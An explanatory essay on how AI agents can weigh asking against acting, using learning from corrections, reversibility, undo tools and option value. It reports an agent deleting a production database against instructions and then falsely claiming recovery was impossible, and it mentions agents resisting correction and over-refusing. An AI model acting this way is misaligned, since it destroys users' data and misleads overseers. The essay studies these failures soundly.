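Here α is the share of the possible improvement that the user normally achieves, and ξ_t is any shortfall from that share in a given round. If a draft is worth 0.4, the best version is worth 1, and α is one half, the user's version should be worth at least 0.7.

The learning rule is short. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the result's features, φ, with weights w* that the system doesn't know. The system starts with all its weights w at zero and presents whatever scores best under its current weights. After each round it adds the features of the user's version and subtracts those of its own:

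w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

If the manager keeps moving the totals to the top of the page, the agent gives that placement more weight until it puts the totals there itself.

*Regret* is the difference in utility between the best result and the one the system presented. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret over T rounds is at most

(Σ ξ_t) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is a limit on the length of the feature vectors and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. When the user always achieves the share α, the first term is zero and the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If users achieve only half as much of the possible improvement, the limit doubles. No algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in general.

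The guarantee matters more to an agent that writes a report every week than to one with a single job. Suppose R‖w*‖ is 1, α is one half and the user never falls short. The limit on regret is then 4/√T. Utilities lie between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2, and the theorem gives no tighter limit than that for the first four rounds. By round 100 the limit has fallen to 0.4.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour contains improvements of this kind, using records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with the help of Google. They took each student's first list of results and moved to the top every result the student had clicked while working on the question. The new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, judged by five people's relevance rankings. Some students had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order,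 and their clicks still improved the lists.

### Assumptions inside the next question

Spoken dialogue systems offer an older example of acting on a guess and letting the person object. If a flight-booking system's best guess is that the caller said "Boston", it can ask "Do you want to fly to Boston?" (*explicit confirmation*) or "Flying to Boston on what day?" (*implicit confirmation*). The second question tells the caller the guess while asking for the next detail, which saves an exchange when the guess is correct.

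When the guess is wrong, the caller has a harder job. The caller can answer the explicit question with just "no", but that makes little sense as an answer to "on what day?" The caller has to reject the assumption, supply the right city and perhaps give the day as well. *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, reports that people become confused about how to respond when a system wrongly presents information as correct in this way, and credits the finding to Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*.

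The correction itself can also fail. Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, analysed how users of the TOOT system corrected its errors. Some users made corrections in exaggeratedly careful speech, but TOOT misrecognised corrections more often than other remarks even when users spoke normally. Recognition was worse the further a correction came after the error. The system's strategy for confirming information also affected the kind of correction users chose.

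An agent that reads typed messages avoids the problems with speech, but it can still put its principal in the caller's position. If it asks, "Shall I break down the calendar-quarter totals by region or by product?", the manager may choose one without noticing the word "calendar". She could object more easily if the agent put the assumption in its own sentence: "I've used calendar quarters. Tell me if you want fiscal ones."

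### Turning a correction into evidence

A correction to one action often reveals a more general preference. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain how a robot can infer such a preference by treating whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, most of them unlisted. For example, someone who pushes a robot arm away from a vase could have pushed it in another direction or left it alone.

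The robot first works out what behaviour each option would lead to, and then assumes that the person is more likely to choose options with better results:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × U(θ, c)) / Σ exp(β × U(θ, c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost never makes a mistake. This formula gives the likelihood used in Bayes' rule.

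Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants calendar quarters, so it gives her a calendar table. She can leave the table alone or change the first column to February. The right table is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is 3. If she wants fiscal quarters, she will make the change with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95%. If she wants calendar quarters, she will make it by mistake about 5% of the time. After seeing the change, the agent should be 93% sure that she wants fiscal quarters, so it can also fix the charts and growth rates that she hasn't looked at.

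The kind of feedback a manager chooses is also informative. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid that contains lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction leads through lava, the person switches it off. A robot that considers the rejected corrections becomes more confident that lava is bad than one that considers only the switch. Similarly, a manager who types "stop" when she could easily have edited a heading probably objects to more than the heading.

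The weak point is that the agent has to guess which options the principal had. If the manager received the report as a PDF and could edit only the file name, the agent would be wrong to conclude from the unchanged columns that she liked them. Jeon and colleagues name wrong assumptions about the available options as a major concern for this approach.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions while helping them. The person is building a house in a version of Minecraft, with a transparent plan of it that only they can see. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, but it can't ask questions. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals, too many for the assistant to list.

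The researchers treat this as an *assistance game*, a type of cooperative game that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also use. Every correct action earns a point and every wrong one loses a point. They first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, and it learned to build little or nothing. The researchers think this was because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and so lost points.

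AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing an action. From the game so far, a neural network estimates the probability of every type of block at each position and predicts what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and pick a good one. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with a simulated builder. To make it behave like a real one, they combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions.

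With this simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved around four actions.

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

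Participants were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high. When the person broke one block from the top, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Jeon and colleagues describe this kind of inference.

None of the assistants could ask questions, so the study doesn't show that acting is better than asking. The study also used a setting where a wrong block is easy to see and takes one action to remove. Some of the most useful help needed hardly any knowledge of the goal. Almost every house needs a foundation, so the assistant could dig one while the person's other actions revealed what the roof should look like. Similarly, an agent preparing a quarterly report can collect and clean the monthly sales figures, which it will need whichever quarters the manager wants.

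### When people can both ask and act

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied players who could either ask or act. In their game, Collaborative Battleship, a Captain tries to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board. On each turn, the Captain can shoot at a square or question a Spotter, who sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. Each game allows up to 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, who played in pairs and took turns as Captain.

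They also wrote a rule for computer Captains. Let h be the chance that the best shot available now will hit, and h′ the average chance that the best shot will hit after the most informative question. The Captain asks if

γ × h′ > h

and otherwise shoots. The factor γ, which they set at 0.95, makes a hit next turn worth slightly less than a hit now. If a question would raise the chance of a hit from 50% to 60%, the left side is 0.57 and the Captain should ask. If the best shot already has a 58% chance, the Captain should take it.

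Pairs who asked more questions aimed better, with a correlation of 0.684 between the number of questions and the targeting score. This doesn't mean people should generally ask more, because questions used up no shots, up to the limit of 15, and attentive players may both ask more and aim better. The Spotter could also see every ship, so premise 2 was true by design.

The players differed widely in when they asked questions. Some alternated between questions and shots, while others gathered information before shooting. On average, people asked about eight questions per game, several early and some later, and so did GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment. Two weaker models asked more than 14, and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, tended to use all 15 at the start. The weaker models spread their questions out more when Grand and colleagues gave them the rule above.

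On its own, choosing the most informative question raised these models' targeting scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining it with computed shots and the rule for when to ask raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 0.37 to 0.76, higher than GPT-5's 0.72.

The rule undervalues acting because its formula counts only a shot's chance of hitting. A shot also reveals whether there is a ship on the target square, which can show where the rest of the ship lies.

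### What a draft can miss or distort

A draft tests the agent's guess about what the principal wants, and the right intent may not be among the agent's guesses. If the manager needs a list of customers who have stopped ordering, neither a calendar table nor a fiscal one will reveal this by itself, but asking "What will you use it for?" might. A draft can still help, because she can say more about it than yes or no. She can write, "This doesn't tell me who we're losing." But she has to volunteer that, and a tidy table encourages her to comment on the table rather than on what she needs.

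Whether an agent should ask an open question or show a draft depends on how much it already knows. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could choose which kind of feedback to request. When it knew little about the goal, it learned most from a full demonstration by the person, and later it learned more from comparisons between two options. Similarly, an agent with no good candidate readings of a request should probably ask an open question, and one that has narrowed the request to two or three readings should probably show a draft.

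Drafts can also *anchor* people, keeping their judgement close to the first example they see. This is a serious worry if people form preferences while choosing, because the draft then helps create the preference the agent is trying to discover. For example, a manager who would have designed a one-page summary from scratch may instead spend her time improving the agent's ten-page table.

In coactive learning terms, an anchored user makes small edits, so α is low. The regret limit still shrinks over many rounds, which is some reassurance for a weekly report but not for a one-time report. For a single job, the agent can show two drafts that differ on the point it is unsure about, or make the first draft so rough that the user doesn't feel obliged to keep it. Asking first can also anchor the user, because a question like "Calendar or fiscal?" suggests that the answer must be one of the two. Only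 an open question avoids suggesting an answer.

Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. In the earlier example with β at 3, suppose the manager receives the calendar table and changes nothing. If the agent knows that she has read it, its confidence in calendar quarters should rise from 60% to 97%. If there is only a 50% chance that she has opened the file, its confidence should rise to just 74%. An agent that ignores this difference will treat silence as approval even when the manager has been too busy to open the file.

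An agent can often check whether the manager has opened the file, and leave its belief about what she wants unchanged until she has. Shivaswamy and Joachims similarly point out that a learning system can easily recognise searches in which the user's clicks changed nothing, and can leave them out. If the agent can't check, it should get an explicit yes before doing substantial work based on the guess.

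## Reversibility and keeping options open

A draft that rests on a wrong guess does little harm if the agent can take it back. The argument for acting first therefore depends on the agent being able to undo its step easily, including its effects on other people (premise 4). Whether a step meets this condition is easy to misjudge, partly because people use "undo" to mean several different things.

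### Three meanings of undo

Someone who calls an action reversible may mean any of these:

- *The system can return to its earlier state.* In classical planning, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, explain, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it.
- *The principal can get her earlier options back.* She can again do what she could do before, at an acceptable cost, even if some details of the system have changed.
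- *The action has affected nobody else.* No outsider has seen the result or acted on it.

The meanings come apart in ordinary cases.

| Action | Earlier state | Principal's options | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file, with a saved copy | Returns exactly | Return | Unaffected if nobody has opened the file |
| Deleting a customer database, with a backup | Returns as of the last backup | Return after some downtime | Customers may have lost service or recent orders |
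| Sending an email | The recipient keeps a copy | She can send a correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
| Publishing a secret on a website | The page returns exactly | Depend on the secret | Anyone may have read it |

An agent that publishes a manager's secret by mistake can restore the web page exactly, but that doesn't make the information secret again. She can change a leaked password and lose little, but she can't regain the option of keeping a planned takeover quiet. An agent can also restore her options without restoring the exact earlier state. If it deletes a rough table and rebuilds it from the sales records, the new file will have a different date, but she won't mind.

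When choosing between asking and acting, keeping the user's options open matters more than being able to restore the exact earlier state, because she wants to end up no worse off than if she had answered a question. But most undo features aim to restore the state, because software can check that much more easily than it can check someone's options.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed version or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

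| Class | Suggested policy |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Restorable | Act, then tell the principal |
| Compensable (a further action makes up for it at a limited cost) | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Never act without authorisation |

Restoring an earlier state can do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test, but a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change to the file. A similar problem occurred in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. After a colleague saved a later version, the usual command for undoing the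 agent's latest change removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

An action can therefore become irreversible even if the agent does nothing more. Deleting the calendar-quarter table is harmless at nine o'clock, but by noon a colleague may have added notes that deleting it would erase.

When an action can't be undone exactly, there may still be a remedy, such as a correction to an email or a cancellation with a fee. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If the manager changes her request halfway through, an earlier action that conflicts with the new request and can only be remedied will cause some loss, whatever the agent does next. If the action has no remedy, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. Better planning can't unsend an email, and Zhai and colleagues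 conclude that these losses shrink only if developers provide better tools or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come late.

They also propose measuring a task by the share of its tools that only read information or have an exact undo, and infer that a low share means many actions that are hard to undo. That inference holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If an agent has one tool for reading files and another for sending email, and it reads a hundred files and sends one email, half its tools are irreversible but only one of its 101 actions is.

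### Acting before the objective is known

Sometimes an agent must act before it can learn what the principal wants. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model this situation as a *delayed specification assistance game* and work out the best way to act in the meantime. Their examples are a driver without a passenger, who waits where many likely trips begin, and an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

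The assistant in the game can see the state of the world but not the true reward function R, which gives the value of each state. It has only a probability for each possible reward function. At a random time t, the human reveals the true one in a single message. From then on the assistant should follow the best policy for that function, so the only problem is how to act before t.

Turner and colleagues prove that the value of an interim policy is

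(1 − γ) × E[Σ γ^i × R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)]

where the sum runs over the steps i from 0 to t. Here s_i is the state at step i, and R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E takes an average over the possible times and states.

POWER measures how well the assistant could do from a given state once it knew the objective, averaged over the possible objectives:

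POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the assistant can collect from s under R. The formula subtracts the reward for the current step, which the assistant can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the total to a per-step scale.

The first term in the policy's value is larger for states that are good on average, given what the assistant now believes. The second is larger for states from which the assistant can still do well at whatever the human turns out to want. If the message won't arrive for a long time, the second term shrinks and the assistant should mostly work on its best guess.

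A second theorem covers the case where the human has the same chance p of revealing the objective at every step. The assistant can then find the best interim policy by maximising an ordinary reward,

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[V*(s)]

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. This is useful because planning with hidden information is very hard to compute in general, whereas efficient methods exist for ordinary planning problems with known rewards.

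### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent sends a manager sales tables every week and thinks she is equally likely to want calendar or fiscal quarters. It could convert all the records to one kind of quarter and discard the monthly figures, which would be irreversible. Each week's table would then be worth 1 if the agent chose correctly and 0 otherwise. Or it could send plain monthly figures, worth 0.3 a week whichever quarters she wants, until she tells it which to use, and send the right tables from the following week.

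With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 every week is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. The irreversible conversion has an even chance of earning this, so it is worth 5. Her message can't change that, because it comes after the monthly figures are gone.

Let W be the value of the groundwork. The agent earns 0.3 this week. Next week it either knows what she wants, which is worth 10 from then on, or is back where it started:

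W = 0.3 + 0.9 × [p × 10 + (1 − p) × W]

Solving for W gives

W = (0.3 + 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

If p is 0.1, so that she replies after ten weeks on average, the groundwork is worth 6.3, which is more than converting the records. If p is 0.01, the groundwork is worth only 3.6, and the agent should guess the kind of quarter and convert the records. The two options are worth the same when p is about 0.044, an average wait of about 22 weeks.

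The reward R′ gives the same answer. At p = 0.1, groundwork earns 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 9.3 = 1.2 a week, where 9.3 is this week's 0.3 plus 0.9 × 10. The conversion earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 a week. The new discount factor is 0.81, so dividing each by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 gives 6.3 for groundwork and 5 for the conversion.

The agent can do better than either by sending calendar-quarter tables and keeping the monthly figures. The tables are worth 0.5 a week on average until she responds, and the agent can then switch if it has to.

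| Chance of a message each week (p) | Convert and discard | Monthly figures only | Calendar tables, monthly figures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.044 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

This is the strategy of acting first and correcting later, and here it gives the best result in every row. The agent can guess and still have its options open, as long as it keeps what it would need to change course. The last column assumes that switching loses nothing. At p = 0.1, the calendar tables remain better than the monthly figures unless a switch loses more than 4.4, which is over four weeks of correct tables.

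### Attainable utility preservation

An agent rarely has a reliable list of everything its principal might want. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and Tadepalli had introduced with Hadfield-Menell in 2020, uses random goals instead. It subtracts a penalty from the ordinary reward for each action a:

AUP reward = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could still do at the i-th of n random goals after taking action a, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An action has no penalty if the agent can pursue each random goal as well afterward as it could have after doing nothing.

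Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grid worlds. In Options, an agent on its way to a goal can push a crate permanently into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. The researchers assumed that the human revealed a new reward function after ten of the 20 steps. They scored each agent on its reward up to then plus the best it could do afterwards, and compared AUP with an agent that only maximised its reward for reaching the goal.

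Over 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent scored higher in 78% of cases in Options but in only 49% in Damage, where the median difference was almost zero. The researchers say they are unsure why Damage differed. When the true reward function penalised pushing the crate or hitting the person, AUP was ahead by 472 and 495 points, as expected, since its designers had such cases in mind. A more interesting test reversed the function, so that the human wanted the side effect and did not want the agent at the goal. The AUP agent was then behind by only 2 and 20 points, because it had kept itself able to pursue either a goal or its opposite.

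The ordinary agent had no reason to avoid side effects, and the worlds were small enough for exact calculation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the scoring rule captures what people mean by a side effect more strongly than the claim that AUP would work in an office.

### What the delayed game leaves out

The assistant in the game can't ask questions, but asking would raise p. In the example with weekly tables, suppose a question guarantees an answer by the end of the first week. At p = 0.1, it would raise the value of the reversible calendar tables from 7.4 to 9.5, so the agent should ask unless the burden of asking exceeds 2.1.

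In the model, the timing of the human's message also doesn't depend on what the assistant does. A real manager is more likely to object to a table with January in the wrong place than to a plain list of monthly totals, and she won't object to a file she hasn't opened. Showing her a guess can therefore lead to an earlier correction, a benefit the model doesn't include.

A more serious problem is that POWER measures the agent's options, not the principal's. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective, or may move to where they can't easily reach it. For example, an agent that locked everyone else out of the report file could still produce any table, but the manager could no longer edit the one she has. AUP penalizes gains in the agent's ability as well as losses, which discourages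 the agent from taking control of its surroundings, but AUP still doesn't measure what the manager can do.

### Quasi-option value

Economists had studied a similar choice decades earlier. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked when to go ahead with a development that would permanently destroy something. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

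Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out a two-period version in *Quasi-Option Value*. Suppose that building on a forest now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the development has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100 because the forest was valuable. Building now is therefore worth an average of 10 + 60 − 40 = 30. A planner who waits but expects to learn nothing would build in the second period anyway, for an average of 20, so building now looks better.

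If research reveals the forest's value before the second period, the planner can build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to waiting:

quasi-option value = value of waiting with the information − value of waiting without it = 60 − 20 = 40

The planner should not always wait. If building now earned 50 in the first period, it would be worth 70 and the planner should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher pointed out that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action without ruling it out. Fisher and Hanemann add that quasi-option value corrects the common mistake of replacing an uncertain quantity with its average and ignoring the chance to find out more before deciding. It is not an extra benefit to add to a proper analysis.

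An agent makes a mistake if it emails a report to shareholders just because its guess about the request is 70% likely to be right. Sending may be better on average, but that average leaves out the value of replies or reactions that could have changed the report before it went out.

Economists have disagreed about how general the result is. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing decisions and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount built. Epstein (1980) argued that with other benefits, the prospect of learning can favour a larger commitment. In his example, a firm buys machines before it knows its product's price and hires workers afterwards. Under some production conditions, expecting to learn the price makes the firm buy more machines. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the general result survives in this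 case under a broader definition of flexibility, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. An agent that cleans the sales data before the manager answers is like the firm buying machines. It can't recover the time, but it can do more with the answer when it comes.

### When only acting brings the information

Waiting has no such value if nothing will be learned in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann therefore treat separately the case in which only development produces the information. For example, an oil company that doesn't know whether a site off the California coast holds enough oil to be worth extracting can find out by drilling exploratory wells. The chance to learn is then a reason to take some of the irreversible action now.

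How much to take depends on how quickly the information comes. If one well settles the matter, the company should not drill ten. Fisher and Hanemann also think this case is less common than it may seem. People can usually study what a forest is worth without cutting any of it down.

Suppose a manager asks her agent to email 2,000 customers about late deliveries. She doesn't know whether to send a plain apology or a discount because that depends on how customers will react, which the agent can't find out by asking her or showing her a draft. If the agent picks one version for everybody, it will send 1,000 wrong emails on average. If it first tries each version on 20 customers, and their replies are enough to show which is better, it will send only 20 wrong ones. It can't unsend the 40 trial emails, but they are worth sending if the manager agrees. The agent should first check whether she has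 records of a similar mailing, since those would give her the information without any risk.

### Undo and damage confinement in agent software

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of a language-model agent's action than to check the code before it runs. They concede that for some tasks, such as an audit report, the process may matter more. Judging results afterwards is safe only if mistakes are survivable, so GoEX offers two kinds of protection. *Undo* reverses an action, and *damage confinement* limits how much harm the agent can do when undo isn't available, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

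GoEX has two ways to undo an action. In *reversal*, a language model writes a second command that should cancel the first. Other people can keep using the system, but the model may write the wrong command. For files and databases, GoEX therefore tries the pair of commands in an isolated copy first. In *versioning*, GoEX keeps the earlier state, using Git for files and unfinished transactions for databases. Versioning is more reliable but takes more storage and can make other users wait.

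When GoEX is used with an unfamiliar online service, it lets the model propose a way to undo an action and records whether that worked, so the model should be wrong at most once. A single failure is a reasonable risk for a chat message but not for the only copy of a contract. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions for which they have supplied the reversals.

GoEX can make deleting an email reversible by saving a copy first, but it cannot take back a message that someone has received. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by holding outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole task is ready to take effect, while making reversible changes in a separate copy of the agent's working state. An agent could then write the quarterly report and the email to shareholders in one go, and the manager could review both before anything was sent. The approach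 helps less when the agent needs the recipient's reply to continue.

A stricter method is to block every action that has no known way to be reversed. Kang and colleagues built POLAR to do this. Before each action that changes something, POLAR searches a hand-written list for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. With the airline, POLAR raised the average task score of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It helped in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, and the score of gpt-oss-120B with the retailer fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

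These scores show that agents complete considerably fewer tasks when they refuse, but they don't measure prevented harm, so they don't show whether the refusals were worth it. Customers often want something irreversible, and an agent that knows this from a clear request has no reason to hold back.

To undo an action, an agent also needs to know what has happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studied what agents do when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. In a typical case, a subscription payment goes through just before the connection drops, and an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. In the main experiment, agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. In cases they could normally complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

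The models in that experiment were small (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with commercial models. Duplicates disappeared when the agent attached a unique key to each request and the server used it to recognise repeats, but only three of the 12 services in the test supported this.

An agent that goes back to an earlier point has to make its memory match its files, or it will look for work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together while keeping what the agent learned from the failed attempt. Of the 435 works on long-running agents covered in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 include any form of rollback, and even fewer include a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

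It can also be hard to tell in advance which actions need protection. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools with suggestions from an AI system and rated 148. The new rating matched the draft label for only 75 tools and was stricter for 67. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

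Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then restored the tab, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab therefore can't tell whether unsaved text will be recoverable.

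### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding service Replit. The agent deleted a production database, which held live data, even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

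When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, Replit told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. He later reported that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. Some coverage, including California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, missed the correction and described the changes as impossible to roll back. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which differs from his post on the method but agrees that the data was recoverable.

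The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the deletion is relevant here because the agent misjudged what it could reverse. It ran a destructive command without permission, then said the data was lost when it could be recovered. The second error could have done as much damage as the first if Lemkin had kept believing it and rebuilt everything by hand. An agent's statement about whether something is reversible is only a prediction until someone has tried to restore it. An agent that plans to overwrite last year's report should first make a copy and check that the copy opens.

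Masad announced that Replit would improve its rollback system and automatically separate development databases from those holding live data, so that an agent's mistakes while building an application could not affect customers' records. These changes correspond to both of GoEX's protections. Replit would also add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now return a development database to a saved checkpoint and a production database to an earlier point in time. On the Core plan, the history for production databases goes back seven days. If an agent deletes a production table on a Monday, the user can still recover it that Friday, but probably not on the Tuesday of the following week.

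## Mixing questions and work within one task

An agent doesn't have to choose between asking and acting for a whole task, because an unclear request rarely makes every part of the work unclear. To produce the quarterly report, the agent has to export the sales records, remove duplicate orders, add up each month, group the months into quarters and write a summary. Only the last two steps depend on whether the manager wants calendar or fiscal quarters. There are at least four ways to mix questions with work:

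- *Do the shared work, then ask.* The agent cleans the records and adds up the months, which it must do on either reading, and then asks which quarters she wants.
- *Ask and continue.* It sends the question at once and works on the parts that don't depend on the answer while it waits.
- *Show a plan.* It lists the steps it intends to take, including "group the months into calendar quarters", and starts when she approves.
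- *State an assumption and proceed.* It writes "I'm using calendar quarters; tell me if you want fiscal ones" and builds the table without waiting for a reply.

### Working while the question is open

Suppose the shared work takes 20 minutes, the table and summary take another 30, and the manager replies an hour after she gets a question.

| What the agent does | Report finished after |
|---|---|
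| Asks, and does nothing until she replies | 110 minutes |
| Does the shared work, then asks | 110 minutes |
| Asks, and does the shared work while waiting | 90 minutes |
| Asks, does the shared work and builds the calendar version while waiting | 60 minutes if the guess is right, 90 if it is wrong |

Doing the shared work before asking is no faster here than asking and then sitting idle, because the hour the manager takes to reply starts only when she gets the question. Working first makes more sense when she can't be reached yet, or when the work may answer the question. The sales records might include a column of quarter labels, in which case the agent wouldn't need to ask. If she usually replies within seconds, the agent loses almost nothing by looking at the records first. Gulati and colleagues found that a question about the goal of a task loses its value much sooner than one about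 which data to use.

Both designs fail if the work the agent treats as shared depends on which meaning the user intended. The company's fiscal reports might count a sale when the customer pays, while its calendar reports count it when the customer orders. The monthly totals would then differ too, and the agent would have to redo them. There may also be little shared work to do. If the agent doesn't know whether "report" means a table of sales or a review of the sales team, it should ask before doing anything.

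With a 70% chance that the manager wants calendar quarters, the agent in the last row of the table has to discard a finished version three times in ten. This wastes computing but not the manager's time, since the agent would otherwise have been idle. The average finishing time still falls from 90 minutes to 69. Guessing would be slower only if cleaning up after a wrong guess took more than 70 minutes, which could happen if the agent had already linked its table to other people's files. The agent should therefore keep the guessed version in a separate file. It should also hold that version back until the manager replies, since she might otherwise use a finished table that she didn't want.

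### Shah's kitchen examples

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) mainly argues that an agent must treat asking and working as parts of one problem to plan around an answer it doesn't have yet. Its first author, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the argument in an interview with TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast.

Shah contrasts two kinds of system. In *reward learning*, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. The estimate can be a full set of probabilities, so the system may still be uncertain when it starts to act. In *assistance*, the approach behind assistance games, one agent does both jobs. It tries to learn about the person's objective, θ, only when that should improve its later actions.

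In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three pies need the same crust. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and then add it. A reward-learning system can't do this, because it asks all its questions before it acts. It must either wait for Alice before making the crust or guess the filling, with a two-in-three chance of being wrong if the three are equally likely.

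Shah says the two approaches become equivalent when assistance is limited to a phase of communication followed by a phase of action. The benefit here therefore comes from being able to ask questions after the work has begun. Alternating between the two modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, isn't enough, because they still don't share information. The acting module can't take an upcoming question into account, so it has no reason to stop after making the crust.

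A second example concerns which questions to ask. A household robot that wants to learn everything about θ, its owner's preferences, might ask what time she eats dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. An assistive robot doesn't expect aliens to come, so it would leave the last question until it learned that they were about to land.

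The robot can also learn without asking. It starts with something obviously useful, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. If it sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie while doing this, it fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. The assistive robot helps while the person is still baking, whereas a reward-learning system could watch someone bake an entire cake and help the next time.

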